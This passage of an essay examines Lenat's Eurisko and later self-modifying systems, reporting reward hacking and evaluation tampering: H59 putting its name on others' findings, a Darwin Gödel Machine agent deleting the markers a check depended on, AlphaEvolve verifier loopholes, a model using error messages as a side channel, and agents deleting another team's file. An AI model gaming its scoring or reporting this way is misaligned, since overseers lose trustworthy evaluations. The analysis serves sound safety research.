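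Russell Greiner, who worked with Lenat at Stanford and helped build the language in which Eurisko stored its units, gave a similar account. In a March 1981 draft, *Overview of EURISKO*, he stressed that the program could in principle change every part of itself, but conceded that for the time being the user made "almost all of the significant changes". He expected Eurisko to take over this work soon, but its edits to its own control code never worked.

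Greiner's remark was about the program's internal workings, so it doesn't contradict Lenat's figure of 40 per cent for the fleets. But the draft is a reason to be careful with descriptions of Eurisko from this period. In its longest example, the program helps an engineer enter knowledge about chip design, asks sensible questions and notices similarities with genetics. Greiner told his readers that he had made up this conversation to illustrate what the finished system would do.

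### The case for doubting the program

The most obvious reason for doubt is that Lenat published no code. Greiner's draft described a future network of Eurisko users who would each add a body of knowledge for the others to share. These users would have been outside witnesses, but the network doesn't seem to have come about. According to White_Flame, Lenat told people who asked in later decades that he had not kept a copy of AM or Eurisko.

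*Revuew of Doug Lenat's EURISKO Project* (Hayes-Roth, 1983) is at least one assessment written at the time. It is three pages long and dates from May 1983, and Stanford's catalogue lists Michael Genesereth and Edward Feigenbaum, one of the creators of DENDRAL, as contributors. It is in Feigenbaum's papers, in a folder of reviews of the research group to which Greiner belonged. Its writers were therefore well placed to question Lenat and see the program run. Neither Johnson's article of the following year nor White_Flame's account of the recovery mentions the review, and it seems to have played no part in the public argument.

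Sceptics can also attribute the wins to Lenat's advantage in having a simulator. A tournament battle took people two to four hours, so the 10,000 battles that Eurisko simulated would have taken them at least 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work. An entrant who practised by hand could have tried a few dozen fleets, while anyone with a working simulator could have tried thousands. Nothing suggests that another entrant had one.

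On this view, the units, the Worth scores and the heuristics Eurisko created added complexity but contributed little beyond the simulator, and Lenat did the important thinking each morning. A much simpler program might have been enough. Suppose 30 medium ships beat 20 large ones, and 50 smaller ships beat the 30. A program that makes random changes and keeps whichever fleet wins will reach a swarm of small ships without any heuristics.

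A program that keeps only the latest winner could loop forever among fleets that beat one another in a circle. According to Lenat, Eurisko could escape these loops. But a simple program can also restart from somewhere else when it gets stuck, so this doesn't show that Eurisko needed all its components.

The best evidence for the heuristics comes from Eurisko's simulation of animals that competed and produced mutated offspring. Lenat reports that the animals hardly improved when mutations were random but improved quickly when heuristics guided them, because related changes such as thicker fur and a thicker layer of fat arrived together. That is the right kind of comparison, but he gives no figures for it in this paper and reports no such comparison for the fleets.

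### What the two wins show

The usual reply to the sceptics is that Lenat had never played the game, yet won a national tournament twice, under different rules each time. He told Johnson that he had "simply talked to people about it" and then had the program design a fleet. Those conversations may have mattered, but he doesn't describe the advice he got.

Luck is very unlikely to explain the two wins. If a six-round knockout had its full 64 entrants, all equally matched, a given player would win two such tournaments in a row once in 4,096 tries. The wins therefore show that the fleets were better than their rivals, but a clever person using a plain simulator could also have produced such fleets.

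Lenat's inexperience suggests that he didn't already know the answer, but he could still have learned it along the way, since he read the results of thousands of battles over many mornings. By the time of the tournament, he may have understood the game better than people who had played it for years.

The dates of the 1981 work are consistent. Lenat created the energy gun's unit on 4 June, a month before the contest, and estimated that the computing took roughly 500 hours. A single machine running 12 hours a night would have run for only about 360 hours in that month, but he mentions using one or more machines.

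The 1982 dates are harder to reconcile with the story that Eurisko adapted quickly. Lenat said that the organisers settled the final rules only a week or so before the contest. His published total for the fleet work was 500 hours at first and 1300 later. If most of the extra 800 hours went on the second fleet, he needed about five machines running nonstop for a week, or he started before the rules were final. An early start seems more likely, because at least one player remembered the organisers announcing the technology limits years ahead. Eurisko's general heuristics may still have helped, but the short notice is weaker evidence for that than it first appears.

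### Haase's attempt to rebuild it

In the 1980s, outsiders could check Lenat's claims only by rebuilding the program from his papers. Ken Haase partly did so. His first version, CYRANO-0, followed Lenat's descriptions closely. It stored concepts as records with slots, in a language that let the program define new kinds of slot, as Eurisko's did.

Haase does not report that CYRANO-0 rediscovered numbers or primes. He concluded from the work that such programs stall because they sometimes make concepts that they can't use to build further concepts. His main example was AM's operation for turning lists into numbers. He then gave up records and slots and wrote a new CYRANO, which built each concept by combining earlier ones in a uniform way.

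CYRANO was meant to do properly what AM had done only once. It would sort lists into classes by size, such as the class of all lists with five elements, and carry operations on lists over to the classes. Joining a list of two elements to a list of three always gives a list of five, so joining lists would become addition. Much of this was still a plan in 1987. Haase wrote that CYRANO had not advanced far enough to show how a program should choose among the many possible groupings.

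Haase rebuilt part of Eurisko's machinery but did not reproduce its results. He did not work on fleets, and his paper contains nothing like H59. In the new CYRANO, small routines ran whenever a new concept appeared. He describes them acting on concepts but not rewriting one another, so a rule that raised its own score was unlikely to arise.

He also acknowledged that he and Lenat used words like "concept" and "experiment" loosely and left the details of how a program carried them out as "engineering problems". Someone trying to rebuild Eurisko would have needed those details.

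### Four file names in a thesis

On 24 November 2023, White_Flame remarked in an online chat on how much Lenat had changed. In his thesis, Lenat gave the location of AM's files on a Stanford computer and told readers "if you want to steal AM, take all four files!" He later guarded Eurisko's code closely.

The name AM is useless as a search term, so White_Flame searched for the file names instead and found SAILDART, Bruce Baumgart's archive of files from the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. The archive held AM, Eurisko and some files related to Traveller under the user name DBL, for Douglas Bruce Lenat. Earlier searches had found nothing because the files were password-protected until Lenat's death that year. Lenat may have been telling the truth when he said he had no copy, since somebody else ran the archive and he may not have known what was in it.

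The same programmer, under the name white-flame, published AM's code separately in *Douglas Lenat's AM from SAIL archives circa 1977*, so people can now try to answer Ritchie and Hanna's questions about it. They could start by counting its rules, since Lenat gave two different totals and Greiner gave a third, 350.

Running Eurisko looked difficult at first because Lenat wrote it in Interlisp, a dialect of Lisp that few people still use. A contributor to collins355's discussion thread considered porting the code to Common Lisp, the modern standard, but decided that even a translation layer between the two would be hard to write.

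Nobody needed to translate Eurisko's source code, because volunteers had already revived Medley, the last release of Interlisp, for modern computers (Young, Masinter and colleagues, *The Medley Interlisp Project*, 2025). By early 2024 a programmer called seveno4 had Eurisko running on Medley "with almost no changes". The running program is much better evidence than a reconstruction like Haase's, because nearly all of its code is Lenat's own.

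### Which Eurisko survived

The short instructions for seveno4's copy of Lenat's program explain how to compile and load a file called EUR, start Eurisko with a command, and set how much it prints on a scale from 0 to 100. They don't date the code, mention Traveller or H59, or report any discoveries.

The logs in the same archive offer a clue to the date. When Lenat started the program on 24 March 1981, it printed his name and "February, 1981", then prompted him on whether to initialize it. Five days later, Eurisko was using heuristics numbered as high as 19. H59 probably appeared later that spring, and Lenat added the wargame around June, so a copy from February or March would contain neither.

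Later copies of Eurisko may not have reached the archive, because Lenat ran the fleet simulations on Xerox personal workstations and the archive preserves files from the laboratory's shared computer. White_Flame did find some Traveller material there, mixed in with other files, but put a question mark after "Traveller" in the title of the announcement. The people working on the files have reportedly promised to release that material. As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published a fleet designed by the recovered program, or an example of a rule taking credit for other rules' discoveries during a run.

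Even so, the recovered files provide a new kind of evidence. Lenat wrote his papers from memory and shaped them for publication, whereas the program printed the logs as it ran, and they include much that he had no reason to show off. On 24 March, for example, Eurisko specialized the heuristic H5 by changing one comparison. The original could act when the agenda held at most seven tasks of a certain kind, and the copy could act only when it held exactly seven. Lenat never mentioned this pointless change in print, but it supports his general claim that the program rewrote its own rules.

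### What rests on what

| Claim | Present evidence | What could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Lenat won in 1981 with 96 ships | The publisher printed the fleet | Documented already |
| He won again in 1982 | Lenat's papers, his interview with Johnson and players' memories | A published result or a list of the second fleet |
| Eurisko found the winning designs | Lenat's testimony | A run from the same starting fleet with nobody editing the rules |
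| Its own heuristics made the difference | Lenat's testimony | A plain random search using the same simulator |
| Eurisko rewrote rules and the names in their credit tags | Logs from March 1981 | Running the recovered program again |
| H59 reached 999 by adding its name to findings | Lenat's testimony, in print and to Johnson | A later copy of the code, or a similar rule written by hand |
| Protected code ended the problem | Lenat says he added the code, but not what happened afterwards | A later copy of the code |

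Rerunning the program is the easiest of these tests. On 24 March, Eurisko found 200 even numbers, 200 odd numbers and 78 primes, which is what a search of the whole numbers up to 400 would give. If the recovered copy is close to the one Lenat used that day, it should produce the same counts and then begin making variants of H1. The variants would differ from those made that day, because the program chose many of its edits at random.

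The fleet tests need a battle simulator. If the Traveller files don't contain a complete one, someone could write one from the published rulebooks and check it by running the 1981 fleet against twenty conventional ships. If the losses in each exchange of fire resembled those Lenat reported, a researcher could start Eurisko and a simple random search from Lenat's original fleet and give each the same number of battles. Readers of his papers have suggested trying ordinary search methods on the game, but none seems to have published a winning fleet.

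If the simple search also found a swarm of armoured ships, Eurisko's special machinery would look unnecessary for that result. If only Eurisko found one, without anyone deleting its bad rules, then the 40 per cent of the credit that Lenat gave it was probably too low. If Eurisko succeeded only when a person reviewed it each morning, that would be closest to Lenat's own account.

A researcher could test the mechanism behind H59 without finding the original, by writing a rule that adds its own name to every conjecture with a high Worth, putting it into the recovered program and watching the rule's score. A rise towards 999 would show that Eurisko's scoring rewarded such a rule, and the code would reveal the formula that Lenat never printed. The test would not show that the program had created the rule by itself in 1981. For that, someone would have to find H59 with another heuristic's name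 in its MyCreator slot, or let the program run for a long time and see whether a similar rule appeared.

Failing to find H59 in the files would prove little, because Lenat had good reason to delete it once he understood what it did, and the relevant copy may have existed only on a Xerox workstation.

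## Credit-stealing and test-cheating in other self-modifying programs

Lenat described only one rule like H59, so it may have been an accident of how he built Eurisko. Other researchers have since built programs that change their own rules or code and keep whatever scores well. Several of these researchers had similar problems, and some tried remedies that Lenat did not.

### Rules that pay one another

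In the mid-1980s John Holland, an American computer scientist best known for genetic algorithms, published a design for a classifier system. Each classifier is a rule with a condition and an action, and the system compares the conditions with messages on a shared board. Rules that match bid for the chance to act, and an action may post a new message that triggers other rules. A genetic algorithm replaces weak rules with new ones, made by copying and recombining the rules that have done well.

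Holland faced the same credit assignment problem as Lenat. If a chain of 30 rules solves a puzzle, the reward arrives only after the last step, and the system has to decide how much credit the first 29 rules deserve. Eurisko recorded the names of contributing heuristics on its tasks. Holland's design instead passes credit from rule to rule. Each rule has a balance, and when a rule wins the chance to act, the system deducts its bid from that balance and divides it among the rules that acted one step earlier. A reward from outside goes to the end of the chain. Over many attempts, the credit works its way back to the start, so the method is called the "bucket brigade", after a line of people passing water to a fire.

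Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, point out that when several rules act at once, no rule has a clear claim to the reward, which the active rules usually share. A rule can gain reward by being active when it is given out, even if the rule's action does harm. They list Eurisko and classifier systems among the programs that do not enforce property rights.

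### A free rider's accounts

For example, with invented numbers, a task takes two steps and pays 100. An opening rule pays 10 for the chance to take the first step, and a closing rule pays 40 for the chance to take the second. The opening rule receives the closing rule's 40 and ends up 30 ahead. The closing rule receives the 100 and ends up 60 ahead.

A free rider is a rule that matches the same situation as the closing rule but does nothing. If one bids 10 and acts alongside the closing rule, it takes half of the 100. It makes a profit of 40 for no work, and the closing rule's profit drops from 60 to 10. If a second free rider joins, the reward splits three ways, and the closing rule gets 33 for its bid of 40. It now loses money each time it does its job, until it runs out of money and the system deletes it. After that, no rule can finish the task.

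Under the remedy, only the highest bidder acts. It buys the whole task from the previous winner, along with the right to the next payment, whether that is the reward or another rule's bid. A free rider that bids 10 loses the auction and earns nothing. If it bids 41, it wins and pays the opening rule, but leaves the task unchanged. The closing rule then buys the task for 40, so the free rider loses 1.

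| Profit per task | No free rider | Shared reward, one free rider | Shared reward, two free riders | Auction, free rider bids 41 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening rule | +30 | +40 | +50 | +31 |
| Closing rule | +60 | +10 | −7 | +60 |
| Each free rider | none present | +40 | +23 | −1 |

Nobody has to spot the free rider or work out what it contributed, because it goes broke by itself.

The system assigned credit to the free rider exactly as specified, so this is specification gaming, whereas H59 tampered with the evaluation. But both got credit for other rules' work, and in both cases a higher score would have kept the rule in the population.

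### Hayek

Eric Baum had built the auction remedy into a series of programs called Hayek, after the economist Friedrich Hayek. The first appeared in 1996. Baum wrote in *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* that its price mechanism let a newcomer enter the market only if it had greater expected value than its direct competitors.

In the 2000 version, each member of the economy was a small program that could bid no more than its wealth. (Baum and Durdanovic call these programs agents, meaning only that they perceive and act, but "module" is less misleading.) When a module's wealth grew large enough, it created a mutated copy of itself, gave the copy some starting capital and took about a tenth of the copy's later profits. Modules also paid a tiny tax on the computing they used. The system removed any module whose wealth fell below its starting capital.

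Baum and Durdanovic set out three principles, for which they drew on Mark Miller and Eric Drexler, whose *Comparative Ecology* (1988) discusses Eurisko alongside markets and living ecosystems:

- Some module owns everything.
- Modules trade only voluntarily.
- Whatever one module pays, another receives.

If all three hold and modules accept only profitable trades, a new module can earn money only by increasing the total that the outside world pays the system.

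They tested Hayek on a puzzle with four stacks of coloured blocks. The program had to copy the first stack onto the second, moving one block at a time, and it got a reward only if the copy was correct when it declared itself done. With a built-in function that counted the blocks already in place, the best run solved almost 90 per cent of problems with 200-block target stacks. Hundreds of modules acted in sequence before any reward came. The rival methods they tried or surveyed handled stacks of eight blocks at most.

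They then deliberately broke the rules in one set of runs, which were identical except that the auction picked its winner at random, with chances in proportion to the bids, as some designers of classifier systems had recommended. This violates property rights because an owner can no longer refuse to sell. If a task's owner values it at 90 and bids that much to keep it, a rival who bids 10 still gets it one time in ten, for a ninth of its value. These runs never solved a stack of more than six blocks, even with the counting function.

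Breaking the conservation of money did similar damage. In some runs new modules brought in money from outside the economy, and more than once a bug in the code created money. Because the program selected for wealth, the modules that collected the new money spread each time, and cooperation on the puzzle disappeared. Nobody planned the bugs, and modules were already exploiting them when the programmers found them, so the bugs are better evidence than the planned experiments that H59 was not a quirk.

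The evidence on classifier systems themselves is less direct. Baum and Durdanovic argue that free riders could prosper in them, but they do not count any in a running system. Their evidence is that classifier systems rarely kept up chains of more than a few rules, which free riding would explain, but so would a rule language that was too weak. The first Hayek had sound property rights but a language somewhat like Holland's, and it solved large block problems only with extra rewards for partial progress. So free riding was probably one cause of the short chains, but it may not have been the main one.

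Hayek also had limits that better credit accounting did not remove. It got about half of a scrambled Rubik's cube right and then stopped improving, because the next useful piece of code was too long for random changes to find. AM had slowed down for much the same reason.

### Would property rights have stopped H59?

One version of Hayek resembled Eurisko more closely, because some of its modules wrote other modules. A tenth of each new module's profit went to its creator. If the creator had altered an existing module, half of that payment went to the holder of the "intellectual property" in the original. After a week, this version performed 30 to 50 per cent better than a control run that discarded the creators' modules and substituted random mutations. But the creators were slow to run, so the simpler Hayek did just as well.

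H59's trick would have failed in that system because the main program recorded each module's creator and each auction's winner, and no module could write to those records. A module could get a share of a discovery only by buying it.

Much of Eurisko's work, however, had no outside source of reward like the one in the block puzzle, where money entered the system only when the blocks were stacked correctly. In number theory, the heuristics rated their own conjectures, so in Baum's terms they could print money, and clear ownership would not have prevented this. The accounting remedy suits fleet design, where a simulated battle could have given the winner a fixed reward, much better than it suits the open-ended search for interesting ideas that Lenat cared about most.

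*Economy of Minds* extends the Hayek design to a population of agents that share one fixed language model and differ in their prompts. Each agent has a condition for taking part, a way of acting, a bid and some wealth.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The closest modern relative of Eurisko may be the Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a system built to improve its own code. Its name refers to a theoretical design by Jürgen Schmidhuber for a program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change would help. Such proofs are not feasible in practice, so Zhang and colleagues tested each change on programming problems instead.

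The system began with a single coding agent, a program that gave the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. In each of 80 rounds, the system selected a parent from an archive of agents, favouring high scorers with few offspring. The parent examined the logs of its own test results, proposed a new feature, and added it to a copy of its own code. The system then scored the new agent on a benchmark and added it to the archive if it could still edit code.

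The language model stayed the same, so any gain came from the code around it. On SWE-bench, a set of repairs to real software, the share of solved tasks rose from 20 to 50 per cent. On Polyglot, which has tasks in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The improvements included finer editing tools and a routine that made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best.

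Zhang and colleagues also used a second test, which Lenat did not have for H59, to check whether the agents had only learned the quirks of one benchmark. The best agent from the SWE-bench run had not been exposed to Polyglot during its evolution. It scored 28.9 per cent there, twice the first agent's score, so most of the gain looks real.

The cheating occurred in a smaller experiment, in which Zhang and colleagues set the system to fix a fault in the language model. Given a very long input, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without using the tool. In one example it reported that six tests had passed, though it had run none. Zhang and colleagues ran each agent on three tasks, scored each task out of 2, and averaged the scores. An agent got one point if a check found no invented tool use, and a second if it passed that check and the model used tools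 throughout.

The check relied on special markers that the agent's code wrote into its record whenever it actually used a tool. If the same markers appeared in the model's own prose, the model must have been imitating a tool call.

In 150 rounds the system produced two promising agents. Agent 96 scored 1.67 legitimately, after its ancestors had improved the logging and begun to remove invented results from the text. Agent 114 got a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, but its code no longer wrote the markers, which the instructions had said to leave alone. The check therefore had nothing to detect, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that the model's underlying fault remained.

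The researchers had hidden the checking functions from the agents during self-modification, and found that this kind of cheating was more common when they did not. Agent 114 still defeated a check that it could neither see nor edit, because the check depended on a record that the agent's own code produced. H59 had exploited the same weakness.

It isn't clear that the system cheated deliberately. A comment in the altered code describes a switch from text markers to a structured format, and a programmer tidying up might write the same comment. The model may have made a careless improvement that happened to stop the check from working. Selection would have favoured the change either way, since it depended only on the score of 2.0.

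The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes one successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the performance of a clade, meaning an agent and its descendants. This is another way to decide how much credit a maker deserves for what it made, a question Eurisko also faced.

### Loose verifiers in program search

Most current systems that evolve programs allow much less to change. The best known is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, in which a language model proposes edits to a program and a scoring routine decides which versions survive. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), which applies AlphaEvolve to a problem in geometry, describes a setup in which the user supplies a harness to run and score each program, and marks one block of code as open to change. The harness stays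 the same throughout.

That design rules out H59's method, because no program in the search can write to its own score, but it still allows the fleets' method. *Evolving Ranking Functions* warns that AlphaEvolve optimizes whatever the harness measures, which may not be quite what the user meant.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a report on applying AlphaEvolve to many mathematical problems, describes a "cheating phenomenon" in which the system sometimes found loopholes in a problem's setup instead of genuine solutions. One cause was checking a condition only at selected points when it had to hold everywhere. For example, if a formula must stay above zero for every number between 0 and 1 but the verifier tests only a thousand of them, a formula that dips below zero between those points can still score well. Another cause was using a cheap language model to judge part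 of an answer, since its judgments were unreliable.

Better scoring reduces the problem. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* advises users to design the verifier carefully, and found that smoothly varying scores sometimes guided the search better than scores that move in jumps. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) reports that such searches tend either to get stuck or to exploit loopholes without a smooth, well-shaped score.

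Other groups have added checks after the search. *RadonBench* (2026), a set of search problems about arrangements of points, allows only four functions to evolve. Each program may make at most 1,000 calls to a search routine and submit at most 32 arrangements. After the program uses up its allowance, a separate evaluator recalculates the score of every arrangement, so the program's own claims of success don't count. *EPOCH* (2026) attaches a record of the supporting checks to every result it keeps, sorts candidates into supported, refuted and unresolved, and replays the frozen results outside the search loop. The unresolved category is useful because a system that must answer yes or no will sometimes pass a result that nobody has really tested.

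Cheating is not inevitable even where the opportunity exists. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) reports an audit of 90 runs, plus 13 earlier attempts, in which language models designed heuristics for a hidden evaluator. Failed programs returned detailed error messages, which revealed where the evaluator's file was stored in 120 of 131 failures. No program used that information or read files outside its own directory, and no model mentioned the evaluator's file in its recorded reasoning.

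Two runs did find an unintended use for the error messages. In one, the model first tested whether a message of its own would come back. It then ran about 150 candidate rules on data it had generated itself and returned the rankings inside error messages. In the other, a program sent back its internal counters the same way. Neither gained access to the hidden data. In the first run, however, the model deliberately tested whether a route was open before using it, which Eurisko's log never shows. The designers have since restricted what a failed program can send back.

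Loose scoring is a problem not limited to systems that evolve programs. In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan published test results for 20 models working as agents on ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the share ranged from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

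The broad definition of cheating includes both tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary to get a job done, as when an agent told to free up space deleted a large file that another team was using. The models were not rewriting themselves, so the figures are weak evidence of how often something like H59 would arise in a self-modifying program. They do show that agents differ greatly in how often they cheat when they have the chance.

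### Protecting the score or changing the incentives

| System | What could change | What did the scoring | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurisko | Heuristics, their Worth, and much of the program's own code | Worth, partly set by heuristics | Protect some of the code |
| Classifier systems | The rules | Outside reward, shared among active rules | Change the incentives, as Hayek did |
| Hayek | The modules | Outside reward, passed back through auctions | Property rights and conservation of money |
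| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's code, including its logging | Outside benchmarks, and in one experiment a check that read the agent's log | Hide the check; a protected part is a proposal |
| AlphaEvolve-style search | A marked block of code | A fixed harness | Protect the harness, tighten it and recheck results |

Hayek used auctions, but it also depended on a lock, as Lenat's program did. Its modules could not edit their own balances or the code that moved the money. The auctions reduced the amount that needed protecting. Lenat would have had to protect every judgment about how much credit each heuristic deserved, whereas Baum and Durdanovic needed only a small piece of bookkeeping and a reliable outside reward. The incentives gave no protection when that bookkeeping had a bug.

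A lock has to cover the evidence as well as the scoring code. In the marker experiment, Zhang and colleagues could have had the machine that ran the tools keep a log out of the agent's reach, and compared the model's claims with it. Agent 114 would then have gained nothing from its edit. For the same reason, *RadonBench* recalculates scores instead of accepting a program's report.

Neither remedy repairs a test that measures the wrong thing. A perfectly protected harness will still reward a formula that fails between the points it checks, and a free market will reward the same formula if the customer does. Somebody has to check whether the winning answers solve the problem, as the people who examined Eurisko's flip-flop did.

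Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring a part of the system that agents cannot modify and that could evaluate and halt the rest, which is close to what Lenat added after H59. They also see promise in letting agents rewrite the process that maintains the archive and picks parents, which the published experiments kept off limits only to save computation. If agents could edit that process, one might gain offspring without improving its score. For example, a change that made the selection code prefer agents carrying that same change would spread through the archive, however badly those agents wrote software.

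## How AI safety writers have read Eurisko

Mark Miller and Eric Drexler, whose ideas about ownership shaped the Hayek program, drew a general lesson from H59 in 1988, five years after Lenat described it. About ten years later, writers who expected AI to improve itself began discussing Eurisko, and others have since cited it as an early case of a machine cheating on its goal. Lenat never published the code, so all these writers relied on what he and Johnson had written. Several retellings changed the story in important ways.

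### Rules that compete like animals or firms

Drexler wrote about Eurisko in *Engines of Creation*, his 1986 book on molecular machines, before arguing in 2019 that advanced AI need not take the form of an agent. In *Comparative Ecology*, he and Miller compared Eurisko with nature and with markets. They wanted to know which rules would lead a computer system to organise itself around useful work. They called any set of evolving, interacting things an ecosystem, so Eurisko's heuristics counted as one.

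For each ecosystem, Miller and Drexler asked which strategy would take over and then resist newcomers. They started with the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournament, in which computer programs played a trading game. In each round, two programs chose whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperated, each got 3 points, and if both cheated, each got 1. If only one cheated, it got 5 and the other got nothing.

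Over 200 rounds, a program that always cheats scores 1,000 points against one that always cooperates, but only 204 against Tit for Tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Two copies of Tit for Tat score 600 each. In Miller and Drexler's simulation, programs that always cheated multiplied while there were others that were easy to exploit, then died out as Tit for Tat spread. The result requires no assumption about motives, because the payoffs alone determine which kind of program becomes common.

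They then set Eurisko beside other ecosystems:

| Ecosystem | What spreads | Measure of success | Strategy that takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living nature | Genes | Biomass and energy | Teeth and armour |
| Human market | Firms and business ideas | Net worth | Being productive and wary |
| Eurisko | Heuristics | "Interestingness" | Rewarding oneself |

A heuristic in Eurisko could raise its score without taking anything from anyone, whereas an animal must eat to gain weight and a firm must be paid to raise its bank balance. On this reading, Eurisko's scoring would sooner or later favour rules like H59.

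Miller and Drexler thought a lock like Lenat's could solve the problem only if it covered everything that assigned a score. But then a large part of the program could never improve, and Lenat had built Eurisko to be able to improve that part.

Preventing rules from rewarding themselves would not stop them from rewarding each other. Suppose a judging rule rates a second rule highly, which gives the second rule more running time. If a chance edit makes the second rule use some of that time in a way that benefits the judge, the judge gains influence, and its high rating of the second rule counts for more. Miller and Drexler called this a "kickback" and expected such "conspiracies" to arise without anybody planning them.

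Their remedy was a currency that heuristics could not create. Suppose two useless rules start with 100 credits each. Every round, each pays the other 20 credits and pays the computer 5 for running time. Their payments to each other cancel out, so both run out of credits after 20 rounds. If they could instead raise each other's Worth by 20 points a round at no cost, both would climb from 500 to 1000 in 25 rounds.

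People outside the system would fund it by paying for finished results. Rules would earn royalties on the rules they created, and every rule could keep evolving. In number theory, the person paying would do much the same job Lenat did each morning.

Miller and Drexler pointed out that Lenat himself had varied and selected Eurisko's protected rules, and had given processors to the versions of the program he found promising. The protected rules were therefore evolving too, through his choices. Many later retellings leave out his role.

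Their account has some slips. They wrote that H59 claimed credit for heuristics, where Lenat wrote of conjectures. They also wrote that Ken Haase's program CYRANO had reproduced many of AM's results, which is more than Haase claimed in his 1987 paper. In describing the lock, Lenat mentioned only protected code, while they described a frozen level holding "certain meta-heuristics", meaning rules about rules. They may have known something that Lenat didn't print, since Miller worked at the Xerox research centre in Palo Alto, which had supplied Lenat with computers.

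They presented most of their argument as hypotheses that someone would have to test by running such a system. Hayek was a partial test, and its results mostly supported the hypotheses.

### Why Eurisko stopped improving

Eliezer Yudkowsky (1999), in *Resend: EURISKO article obtained*, sent an article about Eurisko to a mailing list for technology enthusiasts. He later became one of the best-known writers on the dangers of advanced AI. Fehlinger (2001), in *Re: Eurisko and Paranoia TV*, assumed that readers of Yudkowsky's essays knew what historical importance he gave Eurisko, and thought Yudkowsky had learned about it from *Engines of Creation*.

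Yudkowsky discussed Eurisko most fully in 2008, during a debate on the blog Overcoming Bias about whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that one project would overtake the rest of the world. He and his readers called this "foom". In *...Recursion, Magic*, Yudkowsky (2008) thought Eurisko might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI anyone had built. It was an awkward case for him because it could modify its heuristics, including the ones that did the modifying, yet it "ran out of steam".

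His explanation was that Eurisko's improvements did not lead to enough further improvements. The program changed itself by trial and error or by following simple rules, and lacked what he called insight, the abstract knowledge that lets a person skip most of a search. On this view, a program that can rewrite itself gains little unless it is also good at choosing which changes to make.

Lenat's figures for mathematics allow a crude estimate of how far Eurisko was from self-sustaining growth. The program began with about 50 heuristics in that subject and found 11 valuable new ones in 500 hours, or 0.22 for each one it started with. If the 11 were equally productive, they would lead to two or three more, and those to about half of one, so the process would end with about 64 heuristics. For growth to continue, each heuristic would have to lead to at least one other on average. The true rate could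 be higher than 0.22, since the original 50 might have gone on finding new rules in a longer run.

A reader who commented on *...Recursion, Magic* compared self-improving AI to a nuclear reactor, which needs a certain mass of fuel to sustain a chain reaction. The reader asked whether such an AI would need as much intelligence as one AI researcher or more than the whole field combined. Eurisko was so far below either level that its failure to take off is weak evidence of where the threshold might be.

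The economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in the debate, objected to the treatment of Lenat in a comment under the post. Yudkowsky had complained that Lenat was wasting his life on Cyc, the huge database of common-sense knowledge that Lenat began after Eurisko. Hanson replied that Yudkowsky had ignored Lenat's own theory of why Eurisko had slowed down, which was also Lenat's reason for building Cyc. *Total Tech Wars* (Hanson, 2008) set out Hanson's wider disagreement with Yudkowsky a few days later.

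Lenat thought Eurisko had too little knowledge. According to LessWrong's wiki, somebody had to enter many new concepts and starting heuristics for every subject, as Lenat did with the 146 units for the wargame. He intended Cyc to supply that knowledge once and for all. In *I Heart CYC* (2008), Hanson argued that anyone who admires Eurisko so much should take seriously the lesson Lenat drew from it, which was that AI programs learn slowly because they have so little knowledge, and that clever design matters less than researchers like to think.

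Why programs like Eurisko stall affects how fast AI might advance. If they lack knowledge, progress should come from many people steadily gathering it, and no single project is likely to leap ahead. If they lack an insight about how to think, the project that finds it first could gain a great deal at once. Yudkowsky believed AI development contained "upward cliffs" of this kind. Hanson replied that claiming AI would concentrate power more than any earlier technology needed "a damn good additional argument".

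Lenat's 1983 paper doesn't settle whether knowledge was the limit. It reports no stall and closes with plans for more work on chips, but one remark favours the view that it was. Lenat warned that a program which experiments in a simulator can't go beyond what was built into the simulator. Given a simulator built on Newton's physics, it might find Newton's laws or an equivalent form of them, "but not Einstein's". So Eurisko could spend 1300 hours improving its wargame heuristics and learn only about the wargame.

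Yudkowsky's explanation also fits Lenat's account, in which Lenat blamed Eurisko's failure to improve its own control code partly on its poor models of learning. More facts about ships or numbers would not obviously have helped with that. Someone could have tested the two explanations by connecting Eurisko to Cyc and seeing whether it started improving again, but neither writer had such a result.

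### Whether to build it again

A programmer in Russia posted *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009) on LessWrong, the forum that Yudkowsky had just helped to start. The programmer thought it laughable that nobody had reproduced a supposed breakthrough from the early 1980s, and suspected "a gigantic case of Clever Hans", after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up unconscious cues from people watching it. The post proposed that forum members write an open version that anyone could run.

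Yudkowsky was glad that Lenat had kept Eurisko's code private. He argued that a program can change itself safely only if it has a precise theory of the intelligence making the changes, something like probability theory and decision theory but more powerful. Eurisko instead kept whatever seemed to work, an approach he called "a path that leads to shattered planets, if it were followed far enough". He added that Eurisko was only a first step on that path and had not gone far enough to be dangerous.

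Eurisko replaced the Lisp test EQUAL with the faster EQ in its own code without proving that the two would always agree at that point. A program of the kind Yudkowsky wanted would have proved this first. The Darwin Gödel Machine also tests its changes instead of proving them sound, which is the approach Yudkowsky had warned about.

Readers raised several objections to his warning:

- Programmers rarely understand a large program fully before they first run it, so a precise theory may need experiments with imprecise systems.
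- The human brain is also a collection of improvised parts, and Eurisko would give researchers a second example of how such a system thinks.
- Inventors built working aeroplanes before anyone had a complete theory of flight.
- Secrecy helps a reckless developer more than it helps careful ones, who need to know what they are up against.

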